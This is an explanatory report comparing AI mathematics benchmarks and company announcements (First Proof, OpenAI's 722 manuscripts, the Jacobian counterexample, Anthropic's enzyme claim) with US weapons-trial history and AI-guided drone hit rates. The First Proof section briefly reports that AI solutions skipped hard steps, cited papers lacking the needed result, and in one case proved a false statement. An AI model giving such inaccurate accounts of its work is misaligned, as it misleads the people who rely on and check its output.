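Even those five were not the work of a single model without human help. OpenAI was still training the model during the challenge and tried successive versions. Its staff sometimes suggested returning to a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI disclosed all of this and admitted the process was "not as clean as we would like".

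For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves. They gave four AI systems 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). The systems produced 39 solutions, and 30 expert referees graded them without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without the correction needing review.

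Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. No system made substantial progress on one of the problems, which was in metric geometry. On another, one system produced a proof of a false statement. The referees noticed that the AI solutions often treated routine steps in great detail and skipped the hard ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the needed result.

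The third batch, in October, penalised wrong answers so that a system would score better by leaving a problem blank than by submitting a wrong answer. First Proof (2026) reported that each problem was solved by at least one of the five systems. ProofCouncil, built by an academic team, is a harness that calls commercial models many times, while Humanize relies on the open model Kimi K3, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). The June scores come from the October announcement, which stated how much each system had improved.

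| Batch | System | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | $3,186 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| October 2026 | Humanize (Kimi K3) | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

Some of these scores depend on borderline decisions. Howlett (2026) gave the best system's June result as "six or seven" in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Small differences also mean little on a test of ten problems. If ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra differed on only two problems in October, chance alone would give both to the same system half the time. Humanize's zero is much harder to attribute to chance, which would give all seven problems that Astra solved to the same system less than 2% of the time.

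ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, but it cost about $210 per solved problem, compared with about $5 for GPT-6 Astra. A mathematician who needs one particular theorem may be happy to pay that, but someone with a hundred questions would probably start with GPT-6 Astra.

The organisers' choice of problems also affects the scores. Before the June test, the problem authors tried their questions on several leading models, and none solved any of the ten that went into the benchmark. The organisers dropped one candidate problem because a model had immediately reduced it to a published result. The June score therefore does not estimate the share of all research questions that AI can solve. That share may well be higher for questions with proofs of similar length, but the human proofs were at most eight pages long, and many important theorems need far longer ones.

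Readers could use the published solutions and referee reports to judge what kind of ability each pass demonstrated. Richard Schwartz contributed a geometry problem closely related to his published theorem about Möbius bands. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof, and some reused his labels without citing him. Another problem, about random processes, was solved by a system whose new approach impressed the referees. The score counts a solution to either problem as one point, although only the new approach is evidence of much originality.

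First Proof has received donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company could choose the problems, and the referees did not know whose work they were grading, so the donations had little chance of affecting individual grades.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Companies had also been announcing solutions to previously unsolved problems, usually without saying how often their models failed. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". In August, for example, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

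OpenAI did disclose that number for its next release. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

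The 9% includes partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. That makes roughly 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried, which is not a poor rate for open research problems. The results covered 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics.

Neither rate necessarily applies to other open problems, because OpenAI chose the 4,000. It may have favoured problems it thought the model could solve, or famous ones that were unusually hard. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this difficulty by testing models on a random sample of human mathematicians' conjectures from a collection called OpenConjecture.

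Failed attempts also use computation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If each failed attempt used as much, OpenAI needed about 32 hours for each problem on which it made progress, which is still very little for research mathematics.

The average is also a poor guide to the most striking results. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues inferred that it took far more than three hours. They also noted that OpenAI had published prompts for only ten of the results. For the others, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's description of how much its staff helped.

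The results themselves are easier to check. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% of them. Lean guarantees that each proof establishes its formal statement, so a person only has to check that the statement matches the original problem. For the zeta function, the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mismatch.

Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose need experts to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues reported that 14 others needed repairs, which they considered normal for advanced mathematics.

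Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but that was only the first day's count. Some of the papers also rely on others in the release, so an error in one may invalidate several. For example, a paper on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two others.

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but it has no record of who proved what, so it cannot settle disputes over who had an idea first. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported that, after the August release, critics accused OpenAI of failing to credit earlier work. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for correctness and planned small updates to the paper.

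### A counterexample and an enzyme

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible close to every point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind must reverse the whole map.

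In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he had found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5. The mathematician John Baez (2026) posted the map:

F(x, y, z) = (y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³, 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y, 2x − x³z − 3x²y)

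Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer algebra program can confirm in seconds. The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input can't always be recovered from the output, and the map has no inverse. At the first point, almost every term is zero. At the second, xy is −3/2, so 3xy + 4 and xy + 1 are both −1/2. The first part of the output is then 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4, the second is −27/8 + 39/8 − 3/2 = 0, and the third is 2 − 13/2 + 9/2 = 0.

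Anyone willing to work through the fractions can repeat this check, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the result with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Anthropic's interest in the outcome therefore does not weaken the evidence that the conjecture is false.

The counterexample is less informative about what Fable can do by itself. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge's announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Fable with work that led to the map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao judged it highly unlikely that brute force would have found such an example. This suggests either Fable or its users had a good idea.

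Anthropic's biology announcement is harder to assess. In September 2026 the company said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Hunt reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that the system's function was still unknown in early October. Outsiders can look for the same pattern in DNA data, but they need laboratory experiments to find out what the enzymes do.

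The main dispute is whether the finding was new and how much people guided the search. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that Anthropic's staff had steered the agents more than the company suggested.

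The overlap makes the finding more credible, because two groups are unlikely to report the same false pattern. But it weakens the claim that Claude made an original discovery. If Anthropic's staff pointed the agents towards a promising family of enzymes, the agents had a much easier task than if they chose it themselves from the whole database. The agents' instructions and full logs would show who made that choice. They might not rule out a subtler influence, since researchers can hear from talks or colleagues that an area is promising and pass the idea on in a prompt without realising where it came from.

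## What does the history of weapons trials show?

Armies argued over flattering weapons trials long before language models were tested. The American record is especially useful because auditors reviewed several disputed cases and published their findings.

### Developmental and operational tests

A developmental test is meant to find faults in a system that engineers are still building, usually by measuring it against written specifications under controlled conditions. An operational test helps determine whether the system is fit for use. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) defines it as a test in which military personnel operate and maintain the weapon in realistic combat conditions against a simulated enemy. GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.

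Operational testers judge whether a weapon can accomplish its mission (effectiveness) and whether troops can keep it working in the field (suitability). Suppose engineers test an army radio on a clear day with a fresh battery, and it reaches 20 km, as the contract requires. Soldiers then take it into a wet forest, where it reaches 6 km and they can't change channels with their gloves on. The first result is accurate and useful to the engineers, but the second should decide whether the army buys the radio.

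Making a developmental test easy is legitimate, because engineers often need to know whether one part works before they attempt the whole task. But the result is misleading if they report it to people who assume the conditions were realistic.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

In four tests in 1983 and 1984, the US Army tried to destroy a ballistic missile target in space by flying an interceptor into it. The first three attempts missed and the fourth hit. President Ronald Reagan had recently proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, and the hit suggested that one might be feasible.

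In 1993 *The New York Times* reported that officials had rigged the fourth test as part of a plan to deceive the Soviet Union, and had also misled Congress. Four former Reagan officials made the accusation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. One scientist said, "The hit looked beautiful, so Congress didn't ask questions."

The story was partly right. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that the Defense Department had planned to make near misses look like hits, and had never told Congress. The plan covered the first two tests but did not affect the outcome of either, and the department dropped it before the third. Data from the fourth test were consistent with a collision that destroyed the target without help from an explosive charge. Records also indicated that the interceptor had steered by its own infrared sensor, not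 a beacon on the target.

However, GAO found that the department had made the target more visible in infrared because it was unsure how well the sensor would perform. The auditors considered this reasonable, but the department had not told Congress about it either.

A brighter target gives an interceptor more time to steer. The radiation reaching a sensor falls with the square of the distance, so a target *k* times as bright is visible from √*k* times as far away. If the sensor would normally detect the target at 100 km, and the interceptor and target are closing at 6 km per second, the interceptor has about 17 seconds to correct its course. If the target is twice as bright, the sensor detects it at 141 km and the interceptor has about 24 seconds.

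The fourth test proved that an interceptor could find a target with its own sensor and hit it, which many people had doubted. But it was weak evidence of reliability. One hit in four attempts gives an exact 95% interval of 0.6% to 81% for the success rate, if the system stayed the same throughout. If the engineers fixed faults between tests, only the last attempt describes the final version, and one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate. The test also did not show that the interceptor could find a real warhead, which an enemy would have no reason to make bright and might surround with decoys.

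GAO concluded that the Army and the Defense Department had not misrepresented the interceptor's performance. That is fair in that the interceptor did hit the target. But members of Congress deciding whether to pay for a missile shield also needed to know how much easier the target was to find. They had never heard of the change that made it easier, so they could not have asked about it.

The abandoned plan would have weakened the evidence far more. Suppose a good interceptor hits 60% of the time and narrowly misses 30% of the time, while a poor one hits 10% of the time and narrowly misses 40% of the time. A real hit is six times as likely with the good interceptor. If near misses also look like hits, the audience sees an apparent hit 90% of the time with the good interceptor and 50% with the poor one, so an apparent hit is only 1.8 times as likely with the good one. In Collins's terms, the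 organisers would have turned an experiment into a display.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft weapon with two radar-directed 40 mm guns on a tank chassis. The Army wanted 614 of them, for about $4 billion, to protect its front-line troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. To get them quickly, it let two companies develop competing versions with little supervision, did less testing than usual before production, and relied on components that already worked in other weapons. The Army chose Ford Aerospace's version in 1981.

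The early tests went badly, and the reports to Congress made them look better. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told a Senate committee about a durability test in which the gun was supposed to fire 15,000 rounds and travel 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds and travelled less than 300 miles, because time was short and its subsystems kept failing. The Army stated in its data sheet for Congress only that there were fewer events than planned, which a reader could easily have taken for a scheduling problem.

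By then Ford Aerospace counted 18 of 26 contract specifications as met. The unmet ones included the system's reaction time and its chance of hitting an aircraft that was not manoeuvring. In a five-day trial that summer, three guns hit moving targets but had trouble keeping up with the Army's M60 tanks.

The decisive tests came in 1985. In a six-month developmental test, the gun met or exceeded 141 of 163 specifications, or 87%. But Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, including failures in target detection and survival against countermeasures. The operational test that ended in June was the first attempt to assess the gun in a realistic battlefield environment, and by then it was in its fourth year of production.

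A weapon can meet 87% of its specifications and still be nearly useless, because its mission depends on several things all going right. A gun that is in working order half the time, detects 60% of the helicopters that come within range, and hits half of those it detects will stop only 15% of attacks. Those three weaknesses might account for only three of 163 specifications, and the other 160 could cover minor things such as paint thickness.

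The Army's evaluators and the Pentagon's new operational test office disagreed about the same operational test of the Sergeant York. The Army found the gun significantly better than the weapon it was meant to replace. The test office found it only marginally better than other available air defence weapons. The office also judged it ineffective at its mission, and unsuitable for combat because it was too often out of order. Jack Krings, the office's director, told Time that the gun had not adequately protected friendly forces in simulated combat.

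Critics also alleged that target drones in the gun's trials carried reflectors that made them stand out on radar. A radar signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so detection range grows with the fourth root of how strongly the target reflects, and a drone that reflects 16 times as strongly is detectable from twice as far away. Reflectors can be legitimate, since drones are often much smaller than the aircraft they represent, but they are misleading if they make the drone reflect more than a real helicopter would. In either case, they would have made the drones easier for the gun to detect, so they cannot explain why it failed.

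Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme in August 1985, after the Army had spent $1.8 billion and received 64 guns. "The system didn't work well enough," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion*. Ford Aerospace replied that the gun had met the Army's contractual specifications. The developmental test had found 22 exceptions, but the company had a point, because its contract did not require the gun to do well in an operational test. The warranty required the company to correct any failure to meet the specifications, but did not guarantee that the gun would work in battle.

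The contract also encouraged the Army to keep buying, because it fixed the price of each year's guns only if the Army ordered by a set date, whatever the tests had shown. Buyers can see a lost discount more easily than an unmeasured risk that a weapon will not work. GAO found that officials gave too much weight to the fixed prices when they decided to go ahead.

### Why Congress created a separate test office

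Congress set up the operational test office in September 1983, after the Senate voted for it by 91 to 5. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) attributes the decision to the Sergeant York's test failures and to malfunctions of the M16 rifles that American soldiers used in Vietnam. The Sergeant York's worst results came in 1985, but its poor results in earlier trials had already worried Congress.

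Before the new law, the armed services largely did their own testing of the weapons they wanted to buy. Even an honest service could easily lose track of the results, because several Army groups tested each weapon and reported separately. Connor told the Senate that nobody was responsible for working out what the combined results meant.

Under the law, the Defense Department cannot decide on full production until the office's director has reported to the Defense Secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Because the director reports to both, a service cannot easily hide a bad result. But a service can still build a weapon in small numbers first, and GAO warned in 1986 that this could lead to a repeat of the mistake made with the Sergeant York.

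The Sergeant York is a good example of the office's value. The Army had the same test results and wanted to continue the program. When Weinberger cancelled the gun, he said he was going against the advice of "very trusted and able people", and he probably would have found that harder without an independent evaluation.

### Patriot in the Gulf War

The 1983 law covers tests before full production, so it did not stop the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, from scoring the Patriot missile's combat record themselves. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot became the first system to defend against ballistic missiles in combat. Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and television viewers around the world watched Patriots explode near the Scuds.

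A Patriot missile could explode without destroying the Scud it was fired at. Its warhead goes off near the target and sprays metal pellets, which are likely to destroy a Scud's warhead only from within about five to ten metres. A Patriot that found no target blew itself up as a safety measure. The fuse could also set off the warhead at up to six times the required distance, and the computer would still record a "probable kill", according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*. Crews relied on that signal, and in several cases they reported destroying more Scuds than Iraq had launched.

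The official success rate fell several times after the war, and sources differ on the sequence of figures. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) lists 96%, 69% and 59%, while the House committee lists 100%, 96%, 80%, 70%, 52%, 25% and 9%. Most of these figures are consistent once we account for what each one counts. The Army "engaged" about 44 Scuds, meaning it assigned at least one Patriot to each. The last column uses that total where possible.

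| Date | Rate | What counted as a success | Scuds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | 96% | Reported as intercepted | 45 of 47 |
| May 1991 | 69% | Successful in the Army's revised estimate | about 30 of 44 |
| April 1992 | 59% | Warhead destroyed, weakened or diverted | 26 of 44 |
| April 1992 | 52% | Warhead destroyed | 22 of 42 to 44 |
| April 1992 | 25% | Warhead destroyed, with the Army highly confident | 11 of 44 |
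| September 1992 | 9% | Warhead destroyed, with strong evidence | 4 of 44 |

The 59% and 52% come from the same Army study of 44 engagements. The Army counted 22 destroyed warheads and four "mission kills", in which a Patriot had supposedly pushed the Scud off course or weakened its explosion. Together these make 59%. The destroyed warheads alone make 50%, so the Army may have reached 52% by leaving out two engagements whose outcome it scored as unknown. The committee's 70% is probably the 69% rounded up, although the Army's later estimate for Saudi Arabia alone was also about 70%. The rate for Israel was about 40%. With about 28 engagements in Saudi Arabia and 16 in Israel, these two rates give 59% overall.

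The last two rows differ only in the strength of the evidence. GAO examined the 11 cases in which the Army was most confident. Its report *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of success in about 9% of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. For another 16%, the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The 9% is the share of engagements in which someone could convincingly show a success, so Patriot's true success rate could be higher.

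Patriot's success rate is even lower when measured per missile fired. The Army fired 158 Patriots and counted 22 destroyed warheads, a rate of 14%. At least 45% of the missiles went after debris or false targets, because the Iraqi Scuds tended to break up as they fell. Excluding those missiles raises the rate to about 25%. The rate per Patriot helps officials decide how many missiles to order, but people living in a target city care about the rate per Scud.

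### Missing damage and television film

The Army had little data on how well the Patriot performed. Most Patriot units ran without recording equipment, apparently for fear that it would cause malfunctions. One engineer investigated about a third of the Saudi engagements, but only days or weeks after the impacts, when troops had often filled in the craters. The Army's first study assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone had found damage on the ground, even though some units had not looked for any.

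This assumption can count a missed Scud as a success, because searchers may not find the damage it caused. If Patriot stops a share *s* of the Scuds, and searchers find damage from a share *f* of the rest, the study will report a success rate of *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*). A Patriot that stopped nothing would score 50% if searchers found half of the craters. The Army told Congress that it had done its best in difficult conditions, saying "it was a war, not a test range". Those conditions explain the gaps in the data, but they don't justify counting the gaps as successes.

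*Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) used film that news crews had shot from hotels and other vantage points. A television camera takes 30 frames a second. Between frames, a Scud at the usual height of interception moved about 70 metres, while the fireball from a Patriot's warhead stayed almost still. Lewis and Postol found the first frame with a fireball, measured the gap on the screen between the fireball and the Scud, and divided it by the distance the Scud moved on the screen between frames.

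Lewis and Postol could do this without knowing the camera's position. If the fireball is on the Scud's path, an oblique view shortens the gap between them and the Scud's movement between frames by the same factor, so the ratio of gap to movement stays the same. In one engagement over Riyadh on 26 January, the ratio was about nine, which makes the gap about 630 metres. The Patriot could have exploded at any time since the previous frame, so the true miss distance was between about 560 and 630 metres. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the ratio was at least about three.

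The Army usually fired more than one Patriot at each Scud, so a single miss does not prove that the defence failed. If it fired three at each Scud and one always hit, two-thirds of the Patriots on film would be misses. Lewis and Postol therefore scored whole engagements as well as individual Patriots. When a fireball overlapped the Scud, they looked for damage on the ground or a flash where the Scud landed. By 1999 they had scored 27 to 29 engagements, a few of which may be duplicates, and had found no destroyed warheads. Senior Israeli officials had independently concluded that Patriot stopped at most one Scud over Israel.

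Robert Stein and John Kantelis of Raytheon and the physicist Peter Zimmerman replied that hardly any success could have passed these tests, because a few pellets might disable a warhead without changing its path or appearance. The warhead would then hit the ground at high speed and cause a flash without exploding. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), they accept only eight of the 29 failures, those with extensive damage on the ground. For two of the supposed clear misses, they report that searchers recovered Scud debris with holes from Patriot fragments or pieces of a Patriot embedded in it.

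Sullivan and colleagues, a panel convened by the American Physical Society, reviewed the video method and found most of the technical objections to it unconvincing. They did not re-measure the film, and one member had reservations about whether the bright object in it was always the warhead. The panel pointed out that the Army's 59% success rate allows for only 18 failures in 44 engagements, and Lewis and Postol had found at least 26. Even if every unfilmed engagement had succeeded, the overall success rate could not be above 41%.

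The strength of this finding depends mainly on whether failures identified by a flash are counted. If only the eight failures with heavy ground damage count, the success rate could be as high as 82%, which still rules out the original 96%. Adding the failures identified by a flash brings the total to 19 and lowers the highest possible rate to 57%, just below the Army's figure.

The panel's own numbers suggest that most of the flashes were real explosions. An intact Scud would hit the ground with about 2,700 megajoules of kinetic energy, more than the 1,100 in its explosive, so impact alone could plausibly cause a large flash. But a warhead that had broken off would carry only about 74 megajoules, and the objects Lewis and Postol timed fell at about the rate expected of a separate warhead. The defenders' objection is therefore good for intact Scuds but much weaker for those that had broken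 up.

The video analysis, which found no kills, and GAO's count of four well-supported kills can both be roughly right. The news crews were in cities, while many of the Scuds that the Army claimed as kills came down in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas, so the crews could have missed all four. If they had filmed 28 of the 44 engagements at random, the chance of that would have been only about 1%. Some filmed "misses" may also have been hits, as the defenders argue. Patriot probably stopped far fewer than 59% of the Scuds it engaged, but there isn't enough public evidence to give an exact figure. If the Army had published its score for each Scud, others could have compared the scores with the film and narrowed the range.

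Sullivan and colleagues concluded that a weapon's programme office and manufacturer have too much at stake to be the only ones who study its performance after a war. Stein and colleagues, two of whom worked for the manufacturer, were on the other side of the dispute but wrote that they agreed almost completely with the panel's general lessons.

### The cuts of 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of the posts were filled at the time. Hegseth wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, and estimated the changes would save $300 million a year.

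He later defended the general approach in a speech about buying weapons faster. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He has a point, because a weapon still in testing when a war starts protects nobody. Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts could speed up deliveries but warned that the Pentagon could lose critical independent oversight.

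Reduced testing saved less time than the Army had planned on the Sergeant York gun. The Army planned to have the gun ready in about six and a half years, but by the time of the cancellation it expected to need ten. That was still faster than the 12-year average for seven other major Army weapons. Part of the delay came from the reduced testing itself, because officials had too little test information to justify the next year's budget.

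GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) describes the effects of the cuts. The remaining staff had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well, and a halt to contract work had disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught before the cuts. Such a case could take years to emerge, and would be harder to find with fewer testers.

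The office's list of programmes to oversee fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. Staffing has partly recovered, and GAO counted 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026. That is nearly four programmes per post, compared with about two before the cuts, when the office also had more help from contractors.

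The list also includes few of the programmes most like the Sergeant York. The Pentagon runs about 110 programmes on a fast track that skips some of the usual steps in buying a weapon, and as of February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of them. The office's staff worry that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid operational tests. Congress could require the office to oversee such programmes, an option GAO raised but did not formally recommend.

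Outsiders now find it harder to follow the office's work. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government. The Defense Department said this would strengthen "operational security". An enemy could learn something from a list of a weapon's faults, but the reports were already unclassified, and the law requires the office to give Congress a version without restrictions on sharing. The files were still on the website in mid-August for anyone who knew the addresses, and POGO has posted copies.

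## Do trial results for AI-guided weapons hold in combat?

The German companies Helsing and Stark each make a loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area, dive at a target and explode. Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus use AI to recognise and track targets, and a person approves each attack. The HX-2 has hit its target almost every time in several military trials, but in the only combat missions with a public count, it reached its target about a third of the time. Virtus missed on all four attempts in October 2025 and has since done much better on test ranges. No public count of its combat missions exists.

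### Kenya and Munster, October 2025

Both companies took part in Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya, in 35-degree heat and torrential rain. According to Harici's *‘A disaster for Stark’* (2025), which recounts a *Financial Times* investigation, Stark did not let soldiers fly its drones. It brought four but was willing to crash only two, and both missed. Two more attacks failed that month in front of German soldiers and industry representatives at Munster, in northern Germany, where one drone went out of control and crashed into a wood.

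Harici credits the HX-2 with 17 hits at Munster and five in Kenya. The Jerusalem Post, working from the same *Financial Times* report, reverses the two figures. But 17 hits in Kenya can't be right if Molinelli (2025), in *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*, has the full count, because he reports that the HX-2 was used 15 times there.

The number of launches at Munster is also uncertain, and Harici's account does not give it. *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* (Kohanets and Frolova) attributes the claim of 17 hits in 17 launches to media reports of a secret trial. Helsing (2026) says the HX-2 consistently scored at or very near 100% in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. But five hits from 15 uses in Kenya would be 33%, though some of those flights may not have been attacks. The British Army could settle this by publishing its list of the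 flights.

Stark told the *Financial Times* that it had crashed "hundreds of times" and that this was how it developed its weapons. In Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, a spokesperson added that the exercises were experimental and that Virtus had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya. The spokesperson also said that the version in Ukraine works differently, using a separate reconnaissance drone to find the target. The successful missions are compatible with two missed attacks if most of the missions did not include an attack.

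Witnesses also disagree about a battery fire in Kenya. Harici reports that the battery caught fire on impact, but *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, published by Resilience Media, cites a source who said it burst into flames in mid-air. A mid-air fire could have caused the crash, while a fire on impact could be an ordinary result of it.

### Five of 14 in Ukraine

The HX-2 did much worse in Ukraine's Donbas region, with five hits reported in 14 cases. Militarnyi's *WELT* reports that the newspaper *Die Welt* found this figure in a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry. Politico saw the same figure in the ministry's internal information, according to ECCI's republished article *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). Both accounts attribute the poor results more to technical faults than to Russian defences.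 The faults included an unstable video link, trouble acquiring targets and a "rigid" sensor system, probably meaning a camera that could not swivel, which forced operators into risky manoeuvres.

Bloomberg reported that only 25% of Helsing's HX-2 drones launched successfully in front-line tests by one Ukrainian drone unit, and its sources blamed the catapult. It also reported that the drones lacked some AI components and that Ukraine had paused further orders. Helsing told The Defense Post that the story relied on an unverified internal document (*Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*). The company said that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the HX-2 and that the unit that tested it had asked for over 1,000 more.

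Those requests are weak evidence of a high hit rate, because the German government pays for the drones. A unit short of weapons might accept 1,000 free drones even if two in three missed.

### Better results on the range

In December 2025 General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, said that the HX-2 and Virtus drones had hit more than 90% of the time in recent tests, which was good enough to start buying them. The German armed forces released film of an attack on a truck-sized target at their Altmark range and said that every manufacturer had scored direct hits. Kohanets and Frolova don't report the number of launches, and it is unclear whether each drone reached 90% by itself. For example, if the HX-2 had hit 30 times out of 30 and Virtus 7 times out of 10, their combined rate would have been 92.5%.

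Germany signed contracts with both companies in February 2026. They were initially worth about €269 million each, with options that could bring the combined total to €4.3 billion, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The best-documented trial of the HX-2 took place that spring at Project Flytrap, a US Army exercise in Lithuania. razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* gives the dates as 30 April to 19 May and says that American and British troops tested the drone under active electronic warfare. Its 17 flights produced 15 hits and two near misses. *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that the news site Axios published the figures and a Helsing representative confirmed them. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said users had told him that the drone could find and track targets and fly "even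 under jamming". He also said that Helsing's engineers had been there "in force", so the trial did not test how soldiers would manage without them.

The Bundeswehr then tested both drones with live warheads. Virtus passed in late August and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to Großwald's *HX-2 passes Bundeswehr hot-strike trials; series orders wait* (2026). To pass, a drone had to hit its assigned targets reliably and its warhead had to go off properly, according to a Bundeswehr statement in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). The trials are good evidence that the warheads work, which earlier tests without warheads could not show. But the statement did not include the number of launches or the required hit rate, so outsiders can't use the trials to estimate reliability.

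Later in November, the German Army held its first tactical tests of the two drones in Lithuania, according to Militarnyi's *Bundeswehr Tested Helsing and Stark Strike Drones for the First Time* (2026). The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that both hit tank targets with inert warheads while the head of the army watched. Soldiers could learn to use the drones from such an event, but its audience makes it partly a staged demonstration.

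### How much of the gap could be chance?

The table gives exact 95% intervals for the trials and missions with a reported count.

| Date and place | Drone | Hits | Interval | Conditions | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Munster | HX-2 | 17 of 17 | 80% to 100% | German trial | Unnamed people, through the press |
| Reported early 2026, Donbas | HX-2 | 5 of 14 | 13% to 65% | Combat | Leaked official documents |
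| Spring 2026, Lithuania | HX-2 | 15 of 17 | 64% to 99% | Exercise with jamming | Axios, confirmed by Helsing |
| October 2025, Kenya and Munster | Virtus | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% | British and German trials | Unnamed people, through the press |

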